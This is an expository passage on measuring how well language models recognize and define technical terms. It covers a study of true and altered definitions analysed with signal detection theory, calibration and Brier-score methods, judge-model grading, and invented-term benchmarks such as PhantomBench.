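Ejaz and colleagues, at the University of Passau, used this standard for the largest test of definitions described here. They expected language models to recognize nearly all the true definitions, which had probably appeared in their training data, and to miss many subtle falsifications. Instead, the models were better at detecting the falsifications than at recognizing the true definitions.

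They began with 5,381 definitions and made an altered version of each by one of two methods. The first method, deleting a phrase, produced 2,678 altered definitions. A program that parses sentences looked for a prepositional phrase to remove, then for a relative clause, an adjective or an explanatory phrase in apposition. It removed only one of these from each definition and skipped definitions of fewer than five words.

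Where deletion failed, the researchers replaced nouns and some technical adjectives with words of related but different meaning. They found these words with word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. They also exchanged fixed pairs such as "source" and "target". For example, the definition of an ontology starts with the logical structure of the terms used to describe a domain of knowledge, which they changed to the "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects". Swapping produced another 1,940 altered definitions. Neither method worked on the remaining 763 definitions, so they dropped those and kept 4,618 true definitions and 4,618 altered ones.

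They asked each model whether each definition was correct and told it to reply "True" or "False" with an explanation. They tested six model settings: GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, GPT-5 Nano, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models have appeared since. Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the true definitions and 37.0% of the altered ones. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted 33.2% and 3.9%, respectively.

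The researchers also read a sample of the explanations. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected a true definition, its criticism was accurate but too strict in 62% of the sampled cases. In the other five settings, 86% to 98% of the sampled rejections of true definitions were based on a misreading or an invented fault. Opus 4.6 had the opposite weakness, accepting altered definitions. In 62% of the sampled cases, its explanation discussed the change but treated it as acceptable.

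### Separating ability from readiness to reject

Opus 4.6 judged 69% of the definitions correctly, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning judged 65% correctly. These totals do not show which model was better at telling true definitions from altered ones, because a model that rejects almost everything will catch almost every altered definition. Signal detection theory separates a model's ability to tell the two kinds of definition apart from its tendency to reject definitions.

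The theory assumes that the model has some amount of evidence that each definition is correct. Correct definitions have more evidence on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. The model accepts a definition when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the model's judgments. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the model separates the groups and is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. A positive c means the model is biased toward rejecting definitions.

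Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the formulas in a study of when AI agents should act. With H as the share of true definitions that the model accepts and F as the share of altered ones that it accepts, they are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For Opus 4.6, z(0.746) is 0.66 and z(0.370) is −0.33, which gives a d′ of 0.99 and a c of −0.17. The table shows the results of the same formulas for all six settings.

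| Model | True definitions accepted | Altered definitions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 37.0% | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 5.6% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 3.9% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 10.4% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 7.9% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 3.8% | 0.8 | 1.4 |

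On these figures, GPT-5.2 with reasoning separates the definitions somewhat better than Opus 4.6 but loses accuracy because its threshold is too strict. The theory predicts GPT-5.2 would be right about 75% of the time with a threshold at the midpoint, while Opus 4.6 would stay at 69%.

The analysis also shows that reasoning made GPT-5.2 clearly better at telling true definitions from altered ones. Ejaz and colleagues note that reasoning did not help the model detect altered definitions, and it accepted almost the same share of them in both settings (3.9% and 3.8%). But with reasoning it accepted twice as many true definitions.

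The comparison between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 is less secure. With thousands of definitions, chance affects each d′ by only a few hundredths, but the assumption of equal widths matters a great deal. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small open models that answered factual questions, and it failed in all 42 conditions. The evidence for right answers always varied more than the evidence for wrong ones. For the two assistants, the ratio of the narrower spread to the wider one was around 0.6. A version of d′ that allows for unequal widths is

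dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) · (z(H) − s · z(F))

where s is the spread for altered definitions divided by the spread for true ones. If s were 0.6 here as well, Opus 4.6 would score 1.04 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning 0.75, which reverses their order. The two models score the same when s is about 0.77. A single pair of acceptance rates cannot reveal s, though a test that collected confidence ratings could estimate it, because each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold. The difference in readiness to reject does not depend on this assumption in the same way, since Opus 4.6 accepted far more definitions of both kinds.

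A high c is also ambiguous, because the models may apply strict standards to definitions or simply favor negative answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five older models questions about legal texts, including whether a sentence was a definition. In English, rephrasing a neutral choice between two options as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Most of the models also gave more "no" answers when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement.

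Reversing the question can separate a model's judgment from its preference for a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise and also whether it was a mistake. In four models, a preference for the word "No" explained most of the apparent caution. The other twelve remained cautious after the researchers accounted for that preference. A tester could likewise ask whether a definition is incorrect, so that answering "True" means rejecting the definition.

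Another check is to tell the model what share of the items are false. If signal detection theory describes a model well, this information should change its threshold but not its sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models recognize AI-written text, told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Ejaz and colleagues used one prompt and did not tell models that half of the definitions were altered.

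### Did the test measure knowledge of terms?

The more serious doubt is that the models may not have seen the terms being defined. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a slot for the definition but none for the term, and they do not mention supplying the term in any other way. If the models never saw it, they had to judge whether "period of time for which an object displays a particular behavior" is correct without knowing that it was meant to define an epoch. A phrase like that is neither right nor wrong by itself, so the high rejection rates would be unsurprising and would reveal little about whether the models know the terms. The researchers' categories for faulty explanations include reasoning about the wrong concept entirely, which is consistent with the models not having seen the terms. However, many definitions reveal their terms, and the models could often have guessed them.

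The prompt also asks whether a "technical definition" is correct without naming the standard, so the models had no reason to prefer an official definition to the usual one. Ejaz and colleagues looked for signs that the models were following other standards and found none. The source of their answer key is also uncertain. Their main example of deletion uses the definition of "hyperparameter", but the 2017 edition they cite has no entry for that term and goes directly from "hybrid coupling" to "I/O". They may have used a later version of the database.

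Some altered definitions may still be acceptable. The standard defines "conversational" as describing a system in which the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialog. The altered version leaves out "between the user and the system", and all six settings accepted it. All six accepted the same 69 altered definitions, 62 of them made by deletion. The checks on deletions covered the grammar and length of the result, but not whether an expert would still accept it.

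The models sometimes supplied words missing from a definition. "Demand paging" means moving pages of data into a computer's main storage only when a program needs them. Opus 4.6 accepted a definition that omitted main storage, and its explanation described pages being loaded into main memory. Ejaz and colleagues count this as a failure to notice the gap, but it also suggests that the model knew the term and read the incomplete definition charitably, as a person might.

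Even a few such cases would distort the comparison. If a tenth of the shortened definitions were still acceptable, and the models accepted these as often as the originals, correcting the answer key would raise d′ from 1.0 to about 1.1 for Opus 4.6 and from 1.3 to about 1.6 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. GPT-5.2's d′ would rise more because it accepted few altered definitions, and about half of those would be ones that were still acceptable.

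Some word swaps produce phrases so odd, such as "a domain of aspects", that a reader could reject them without knowing the term. Every setting except Opus 4.6 caught at least 95% of the swaps. Opus 4.6 caught 83% of them but only 48% of the deletions.

The study did not record how confident the models were, but its results show how confident they should have been. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right 89% of the time when it called a definition correct and 59% of the time when it called one incorrect. If calibrated, it would have been much less confident when it rejected a definition than when it accepted one.

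These figures hold only when half of the definitions are wrong. In a document with 950 right definitions and 50 wrong ones, the same model would reject about 48 of the wrong ones and 635 of the right ones. Only 7% of its rejections would be justified, so a confidence of 59% that was calibrated on the test would be far too high for this document.

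## Getting a confidence for a definition and scoring it

A calibration test turns each term into two entries, a confidence and a mark of right or wrong. For the false positive rate, a tester can get them in this way:

1. Write a question that fits only one sense of the term, such as "In medical testing, what is the false positive rate?"
2. Ask the model the question 20 times, each time in a new conversation.
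3. Group the answers that express the same definition. The share of answers in the largest group is the sampled confidence.
4. Show the model a definition from the largest group and ask for the probability that it is right. This is the verbalized confidence.
5. Compare the definition with the answer key and mark it right or wrong.

The tester repeats this for many terms before computing a Brier score. Even with 100 terms, chance can move an accuracy of 80% by eight points in either direction.

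Some question formats avoid the difficult steps of grouping and marking.

### Four question formats

In the examples below, FP, TN, TP and FN count false positives, true negatives, true positives and false negatives.

| Format | Example | Right by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Free definition | What is the false positive rate? | Almost never |
| True or false | The false positive rate is FP/(FP + TP). True or false? | 50% |
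| Choice among near-definitions | Which is the false positive rate: FP/(FP + TN), FP/(FP + TP), FP/(TP + FN) or FP/(all cases)? | 25% |
| Borderline case | A test for one disease flags a patient who has only a different disease. Is this a false positive? | 50% |

A free-form definition shows whether the model can produce the meaning unaided, as it must when a user asks what a term means. It also lets the model be vague. For example, "How often a test gives false positives" contains no obvious error but is too imprecise to use in a calculation.

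A true-or-false question tests recognition, so a model can reject a false definition without knowing the true one. A preference for one answer word can also distort the result, as the test of software engineering terms showed. The tester has to score the model's confidence in the option it favors, as Michael and colleagues do, so a model that puts 30% on "true" has answered "false" with 70% confidence. Small changes in wording matter too, because one restrictive word can reverse the correct answer. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which covers a method of organizing software projects, models got about 87.5% of true-or-false questions right and 94.5% of multiple-choice questions with a single answer. The two formats apparently used different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

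A choice among near-definitions tests whether the model can tell a definition from similar ones, so the wrong options should be ones that people actually confuse with the right one. The options also help the model, which may succeed by picking the least wrong one, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) points out. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), accuracy on identical problems was 12 to 39 points lower when models had to compute the answer than when they could choose it, though some of that drop came from having to write a working program and some from faulty answer keys. Even so, a model that always states 85% confidence could be calibrated when it chooses among definitions and badly overconfident when it writes its own.

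Borderline cases test how a model uses a term, but they mislead when rival definitions give the same answer. A model that divides by the wrong total would still get the example in the table right, because both formulas count the same false positives.

### How grouping decides the confidence

Suppose a model defines the false positive rate 20 times. Thirteen answers divide the false positives by all real negatives, six divide them by all flagged cases, and one is vague. A coarse rule that groups answers meaning "the share of mistaken positives" puts all 20 in one group, for a sampled confidence of 100%. A finer rule that also separates answers by denominator leaves 13 in the largest group, for a confidence of 65%.

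The effect on a calibration score also depends on how finely the tester grades the answers. Suppose the model's answers split this way for each of 100 terms, and its most common definition is right for 65 of them.

| Grouping | Marking | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Fine | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Coarse | Fine | 100% | 65% | 0.35 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. With coarse grouping and coarse marking, the model looks perfectly calibrated only because the test doesn't check denominators. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model can be calibrated under one grouping rule and not under another, so a calibration figure for definitions means little unless the grouping rule is stated.

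Researchers usually leave the grouping to software, and the common tools seem poorly suited to definitions. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested several on pairs of factual answers. A sentence encoder, which compares texts by converting them to lists of numbers, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact. Programs that check whether one sentence implies another made the opposite mistake, giving only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers of very different lengths. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for this purpose that did better, but they trained it on answers to factual questions. Two definitions with different denominators look much like the contradictory pairs that the ordinary encoder failed to tell apart.

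A language model can also group the answers, but the result depends on its instructions. The prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) says to ignore differences in wording and length. That works for "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein", but a model might treat "of all healthy patients" as a difference in wording. In *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, GPT-5-mini grouped together answers that recommended the same drug or just the same class of drug. The study calls such grouping underdetermined because more than one division can be valid.

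Definitions matter for how they settle cases, so a working rule is to group two together only if they give the same result on every case in a fixed test set. For the false positive rate, each case is a table of counts. With 60 false positives, 950 real negatives and 100 flagged cases, dividing the false positives by the real negatives gives 6.3%, while dividing them by the flagged cases gives 60%, so the two formulas belong in separate groups. "One minus the specificity" also gives 6.3%, since specificity is the share of real negatives that the test leaves unflagged (890 of 950). It therefore joins the 13, despite its different wording.

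The cases have to distinguish between the definitions a model is likely to give. With 10 false positives, 30 true negatives and 30 true positives, both formulas give 25%, so the case can't distinguish them. A tester can collect definitions in a trial run, add known confusions, and check that at least one case distinguishes each pair that differs in meaning. It also helps to decide in advance whether to count odd cases, such as a population with no real negatives, where the right formula gives 0/0. Answers too vague to give a verdict belong to no group but still count toward the total, so the confidence in the example is 13/20 (65%), not 13/19 (68%).

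If a language model applies the definitions to the cases, replacing the term with "quantity X" makes it harder for the model to fall back on the meaning it already knows. Models also differ in how reliably they follow a stated definition. When Wu and Xiao gave models familiar words with a new meaning stated in the prompt, GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of items, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it on only 63%.

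Even with perfect grouping, 20 samples give only a rough estimate. An observed 65% is compatible with a true share from about 43% to 82%. The largest group also tends to look larger than it is, because chance partly determines which group is largest. Over ten samples, a model split evenly between two definitions would average 62% sampled confidence rather than 50%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removed this bias by choosing the answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. With 50 samples per question, this lowered the ECE of five commercial models on all three question sets, but never by more than 0.02. The bias matters more with fewer samples.

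### Marking definitions right or wrong

The test cases can also be used for much of the grading, since a correct definition gives the same verdict as the answer key on every case. A rubric, or list of requirements, covers what the cases miss. For the false positive rate, it might require an answer to have only false positives in the numerator, all actual negatives in the denominator, and no false statements. The definition should pass only if it meets every requirement, because calibration compares confidence with a right-or-wrong outcome.

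Large tests usually rely on a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with human experts on mathematics, describes cases in which a judge named a student's key error but still gave too high a score. It is safer to have the judge check each requirement and to calculate the score by a fixed rule. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) supports this approach. It used judges to compare pairs of answer-selection rules in 48 combinations of rules and answer groups. When the judges gave scores on a five-point scale, their systematic errors worked against the human result in 29 combinations for a DeepSeek judge and 21 for a MiniMax judge. When the judges only named the type of error and a fixed table supplied the score, this happened in four combinations for each judge.

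Judges can also be too strict. In the same study, judges using reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Wrong rejections make a model look more overconfident than it is.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the model have the opposite effect. Suppose a model gives 100 definitions at 90% confidence and 70 are right. If the judge shares the model's mistake on 20 of the other 30 and marks them correct, the measured accuracy is 90% and the results don't show the model's overconfidence.

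An answer key does not reliably prevent this. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers in answer keys with wrong ones and tested whether 13 judge models would still follow the key. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than three points. The problem nearly disappeared when the altered key matched the judge's own belief, and none of the four prompting methods tested on GPT-4o eliminated it. A judge with this weakness might mark the official definition of "errata" wrong and the usual one right, regardless of the key.

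*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that having the judge answer the question first improved error detection when the judge knew the answer, but a judge that was confident in a wrong answer then used that answer to grade. Using a judge from another company may not help much. On Wu and Xiao's questions about invented workplaces, DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra failed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors had been independent.

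*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of accuracy. In the simplest correction of this kind, t is the share of right definitions that the judge passes and f is the share of wrong ones that it passes:

accuracy = (share passed − f)/(t − f)

In the example, the judge passes all the correct definitions and 20 of the 30 wrong ones, so the corrected accuracy is (0.9 − 0.667)/(1 − 0.667) = 0.7. A tester can estimate t and f by marking a random sample by hand. Measuring calibration requires separate estimates of t and f for each level of confidence, because the mistakes that two models share may well be the ones to which they give the highest confidence.

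### Asking the model how sure it is

A tester can ask a model for a probability before or after it answers. *Beyond Calibration* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ways. The models first saw only the question and estimated their chance of solving it. After answering, they saw the question again with their own answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

The later rating helped most on some of the tasks that required working out an answer. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.79. On logic problems, GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.29, although Claude's calibration got worse. The later rating was hardly any better on trivia, which is probably the task closest to recalling a definition.

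Another reason to ask for confidence after the model gives a definition is that a rating given beforehand applies to the whole term, so it cannot distinguish the 13 answers with one denominator from the six with the other. The earlier rating is more useful for deciding whether to look a term up. But asking afterward does not reveal when a model has confidently made something up. Among 200 wrong answers that annotators examined for *Beyond Calibration*, those containing made-up knowledge had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and 76% after.

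A model's stated confidence also depends on the exact wording of the answer it rates. Kim and Kang gave five small open models answers to questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. On trivia, replacing one accepted form of a right answer with another changed the stated confidence by 11 points. Across all their question sets, right answers got only 6 points more than plausible wrong ones. A tester should therefore show the model its own definition word for word and save that wording.

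Other self-ratings may predict whether a model's answer is right better than confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10, along with confidence. Effort or ability usually separated right from wrong answers better than confidence did. Using the best rating for each model improved AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, though this overstates the gain because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were most informative on recall tasks. Stating a familiar definition is probably closer to recall, and calculating a rate from a table is closer to reasoning, so it makes sense to collect all three ratings.

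A Brier score requires a probability, so an effort rating has to be converted before it can be scored. The tester can do this with a separate set of marked definitions. If 60% of the definitions with an effort rating of 7 were right, a rating of 7 becomes 60%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead used standardized ratings in place of probabilities. That choice affects their finding that effort had the lowest calibration error, but not their AUROC results.

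### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score combines two properties that a tester needs to see separately: whether the confidence is at the right level, and whether it distinguishes right definitions from wrong ones. Consider all the answers with the same confidence p, and let a be the share of them that are right. Their average squared error is

a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (p − a)² is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Averaging over all the groups, with ā as the overall accuracy, gives

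Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first sum is the calibration error, or reliability, the second is the resolution, and the last term is the uncertainty.

Suppose a model gives ten definitions at 90% confidence and gets seven right, and gives another ten at 50% confidence and gets three right. Its overall accuracy is 50%.

calibration error = ½ · (0.9 − 0.7)² + ½ · (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04

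resolution = ½ · (0.7 − 0.5)² + ½ · (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04

uncertainty = 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25

Brier score = 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25

A model with the same accuracy that gave every definition 50% confidence would also score 0.25, but its calibration error and resolution would both be zero. The overconfident model is more useful because subtracting 20 points from each of its confidences would remove the calibration error and lower its score to 0.21. No such shift can improve the score of the model that always gives 50%.

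### Signs of a faulty measurement

Most faults in these tests leave a trace that a tester can look for.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Grouping is too coarse | Definitions in one group give different results on a test case |
| Grouping is too fine | Separate groups agree on every case, and sampled confidence is far below accuracy |
| The same few samples choose and score the answer | The answer's share falls in fresh samples |
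| The options give the answer away | Accuracy drops sharply when the model must write the definition itself |
| The answer key is wrong or too narrow | Specialists accept many of the model's confident "errors" |
| The judge ignores the key | Its verdicts stay the same when a rival definition replaces the one in the key |
| Stated confidence hardly varies | Resolution is near zero, even if ECE is low |

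A model can give nearly the same confidence for every question in one set but not in another. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a confidence of 100 on eleven of twelve factual questions and 95 on the other, though it got only eight right. On a different set of 24 questions, its confidence rose with its accuracy.

On the same twelve questions, the automatic marker rejected a correct list of Nobel Prize winners because the model had added a middle initial. At 100% confidence, one such marking error adds 1/12, or about 0.08, to the test's Brier score.

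Answer keys written by models need particular care. Wu and Xiao had two models check the answers to 20 questions from each of their four sets against the source documents. Both models agreed with the key on 18 of the 20 questions about invented workplaces, but on only 13 of the 20 about real contracts and 3 of the 20 from Reddit glossaries.

High agreement between samples with low accuracy may be a real property of the model. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, its most common answer made up 84% of its samples on average but was right 48% of the time. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.20 compared with 0.35 for sampled confidence. A tester who finds this pattern with definitions should grade a sample of the confident errors by hand to check whether they are real errors, which would mean the model is overconfident.

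## Testing with invented terms

An invented term such as "false recovery quotient" avoids most problems with answer keys. No standard defines it, no experts disagree about it, and any definition a model gives is wrong. The grader only has to decide whether the model answered as if the term were real. A calibrated model should abstain, or at least say it is guessing.

### Over-claiming in people

Researchers have tested people this way since at least 1972, when Phillips and Clancy asked consumers how familiar they were with books, films and television programs that did not exist. When people said they knew these works, Phillips and Clancy called it "over-claiming".

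*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire that mixes 120 real items with 30 invented ones, called foils. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The researchers use signal detection theory to separate knowledge (d′) from readiness to claim it (c). In a preliminary study of 44 students, d′ correlated with IQ scores (0.48), and readiness to claim knowledge correlated with how much general knowledge the students thought they had (0.40).

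A much larger study of invented concepts also linked over-claiming to overconfidence. *Overclaiming* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2023) used a survey that asked 40,550 teenagers in English-speaking countries how well they knew 16 mathematical terms, including three fake ones: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". Two-thirds of the quarter who over-claimed most were confident that they could calculate a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of the quarter who over-claimed least. Among students of equal measured ability, the heavy over-claimers were still more confident in their mathematics.

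Many of the other students claimed to know "proper number" but not the other two fakes. Jerrim and colleagues suggest that some had misread it, which would be an honest mistake. Researchers also dispute what the questionnaires measure. In *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, Ludeke and Makransky compared the self-descriptions of 704 adults with independent evidence, such as ratings by people who knew them. They found minimal support for using the questionnaire to detect people who misrepresent themselves.

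### How PhantomBench works

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) applied the idea to language models with 36,901 invented terms and 25,510 invented entities, such as events, places and creative works. A program made each new term by replacing half of the words in a real term with either real words from other terms or blends of two words. For example, it combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". About 82% of the terms come from biomedical sources, and the rest come from science glossaries and a list of legal terms.

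The program made up entity names by joining a common pattern to a more specific phrase. For example, it joined "Methods in" to "Intelligent Human" to name a conference.

Jung and Gonen then searched for each of 109,573 candidates, in four styles of capitalization, in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once, along with some entities whose names followed overused patterns. Two people rated a sample of the rest and found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but the invented entities less specific than real entities.

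The researchers asked each model whether a term exists, what it means, when it originated and where it was discovered or is used. They adapted these questions for entities. For some terms, they also asked about word origins, applications and related concepts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, classified each response as an abstention or not. Abstentions included expressing uncertainty, questioning the premise and asking for context. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that were not abstentions. Four people labeled 120 responses, and the judge matched them about as well as they matched one another.

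Jung and Gonen tested six open models on the whole collection and another 17 models on smaller subsets, including one with 1,060 terms and one with 1,200 entities. The 23 models include four Google Gemini models, the latest being Gemini 3.6 Flash, but none of the main commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

Models were much more likely to doubt an invented term when asked whether it existed than when asked what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 6.3% of invented terms as real when asked about existence and 41.6% when asked about meaning. It answered each question once for each of the 1,060 terms, so it must have defined at least 374 terms (35%) in one conversation and doubted or rejected them in another.

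The table shows how often each model treated an invented term or entity as real. The models at the top did so more often for terms than for entities when asked about meaning, and those at the bottom did so more often for entities.

| Model | Terms: exists? | Terms: meaning? | Entities: exists? | Entities: meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 8.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
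| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5% | 27.6% | 7.2% | 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% | 17.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 15.2% | 66.8% |
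| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.8% | 22.8% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.1% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 3.9% | 57.7% |

Every model in the table defined invented terms more often than it confirmed that they existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to make things up when the question presupposes that the term is real. Part of this difference may be reasonable, since people seldom ask what a word means unless they have seen it somewhere, while "Does this term exist?" suggests doubt. But a model that was unsure whether the term existed could have defined it with a caveat, which the judge would have counted as an abstention.

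Models differ in whether they more often treat invented terms or invented entities as real. When asked about meaning, the first six models in the table treated terms as real clearly more often than entities, while GPT-OSS and four of the five Qwen 3 models did the opposite. The remaining differences are under four points and could mostly be due to chance.

Whether a model answers more often about invented terms or invented entities can also depend on the question. Llama 3.3 70B gave meanings for 51% of the terms and 24% of the entities, but gave places for 22% of the terms and 36% of the entities. An invented festival should have a location, but an invented medical term need not. The terms and entities also differ in subject matter and in how specific their names sound, which limits what the comparison can show about concepts and facts.

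### Model size, reasoning and specialist training

Larger models were not reliably better. Among the Qwen 3 models, the rate for the meaning of terms fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. Llama's rate almost doubled from the 8-billion to the 70-billion model, although these come from different releases (3.1 and 3.3), so size may not be the only cause.

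Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinated more than the others, but they compared different models rather than one model with and without reasoning. Within GPT-OSS 20B, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium reduced the hallucination rate on questions about the meaning of terms from 54.8% to 41.0%. These rates cover only finished answers, and at medium effort the model ran out of space on about a fifth of the questions. If every unfinished answer had been a hallucination, the rate would have been 52.5%, slightly lower than at low effort. Under the same assumption, the rate for entities would not have been lower at medium effort, because about 40% of the answers were unfinished.

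Specialist training had mixed effects. The medical model MedGemma 4B treated invented medical terms as real in 47% of its answers, averaged over the four basic questions, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral, another medical model, did so in 76% of its answers, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model. On invented legal terms, the rate was 90% for the specialist model SaulLM and 64% for Mistral. A model that has learned more of a field's vocabulary may also have learned to write convincing definitions in that field's style.

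### Rare real terms

Abstention rates for invented terms also give some indication of abstention rates for real terms that a model has seldom encountered. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with real ones that appeared at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the abstention rates for the two groups had a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.31 between invented concepts and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times.

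The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by saying they were unsure or suggesting that the user meant something else. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but declined to give the requested detail.

This supports using invented terms to estimate how often a model will attempt to define rare ones. It doesn't show how accurate those definitions would be, because the comparison measured only abstention. The correlation is also across groups of questions, so it gives little information about which particular rare terms a model will attempt.

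### What a hallucination rate leaves out

Some invented terms have an obvious interpretation. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" could mean skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model could say that this is not an established term and also explain what it would mean, without contradicting itself. The judge should accept such an explanation if the model labels it as an interpretation, but not if the model presents the term as real.

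Questions about dates are less open to this objection, because a model cannot infer when a term originated from its parts. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave unhedged answers to 14.1% of the questions about when invented terms originated, which exceeds its 6.3% for existence by a smaller margin. The 14.1% may understate false belief, since the judge counted a response as an abstention if the model assumed the term was real but said it had no particular date.

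Invented terms that turn out to exist are a smaller problem. Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for the 2,260 terms and entities in the two main subsets, and it flagged 4.6% as real. Removing them changed no rate by more than 1.2 points.

An abstention can also contain false statements. The researchers read 64 abstentions and found invented or incorrect information about related subjects in 11 of them. For example, when asked about the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", one model expressed doubt and then gave false details about a different incident.

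A low hallucination rate may come from abstaining too readily. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had some of the lowest rates on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones. The scoring Paulhus and colleagues used for people can detect this. Suppose one model defines 60% of rare real terms and 40% of invented ones, while another defines 20% and 9%. Both have a d′ of about 0.5, so they are equally good at telling real terms from invented ones, even though the second hallucinates less.

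Abstention rates do not measure confidence, and asking for the probability that each term exists tests calibration properly only if the list includes real terms. If every term is invented, the right probability is always zero, so the expected calibration error equals the average stated probability, and a model that gives every term a probability of zero gets a perfect score. A better test would mix invented terms with rare real ones and score the stated probabilities with a Brier score and an AUROC. It could then ask for definitions in separate conversations to see whether the model defines terms it rated unlikely to exist.

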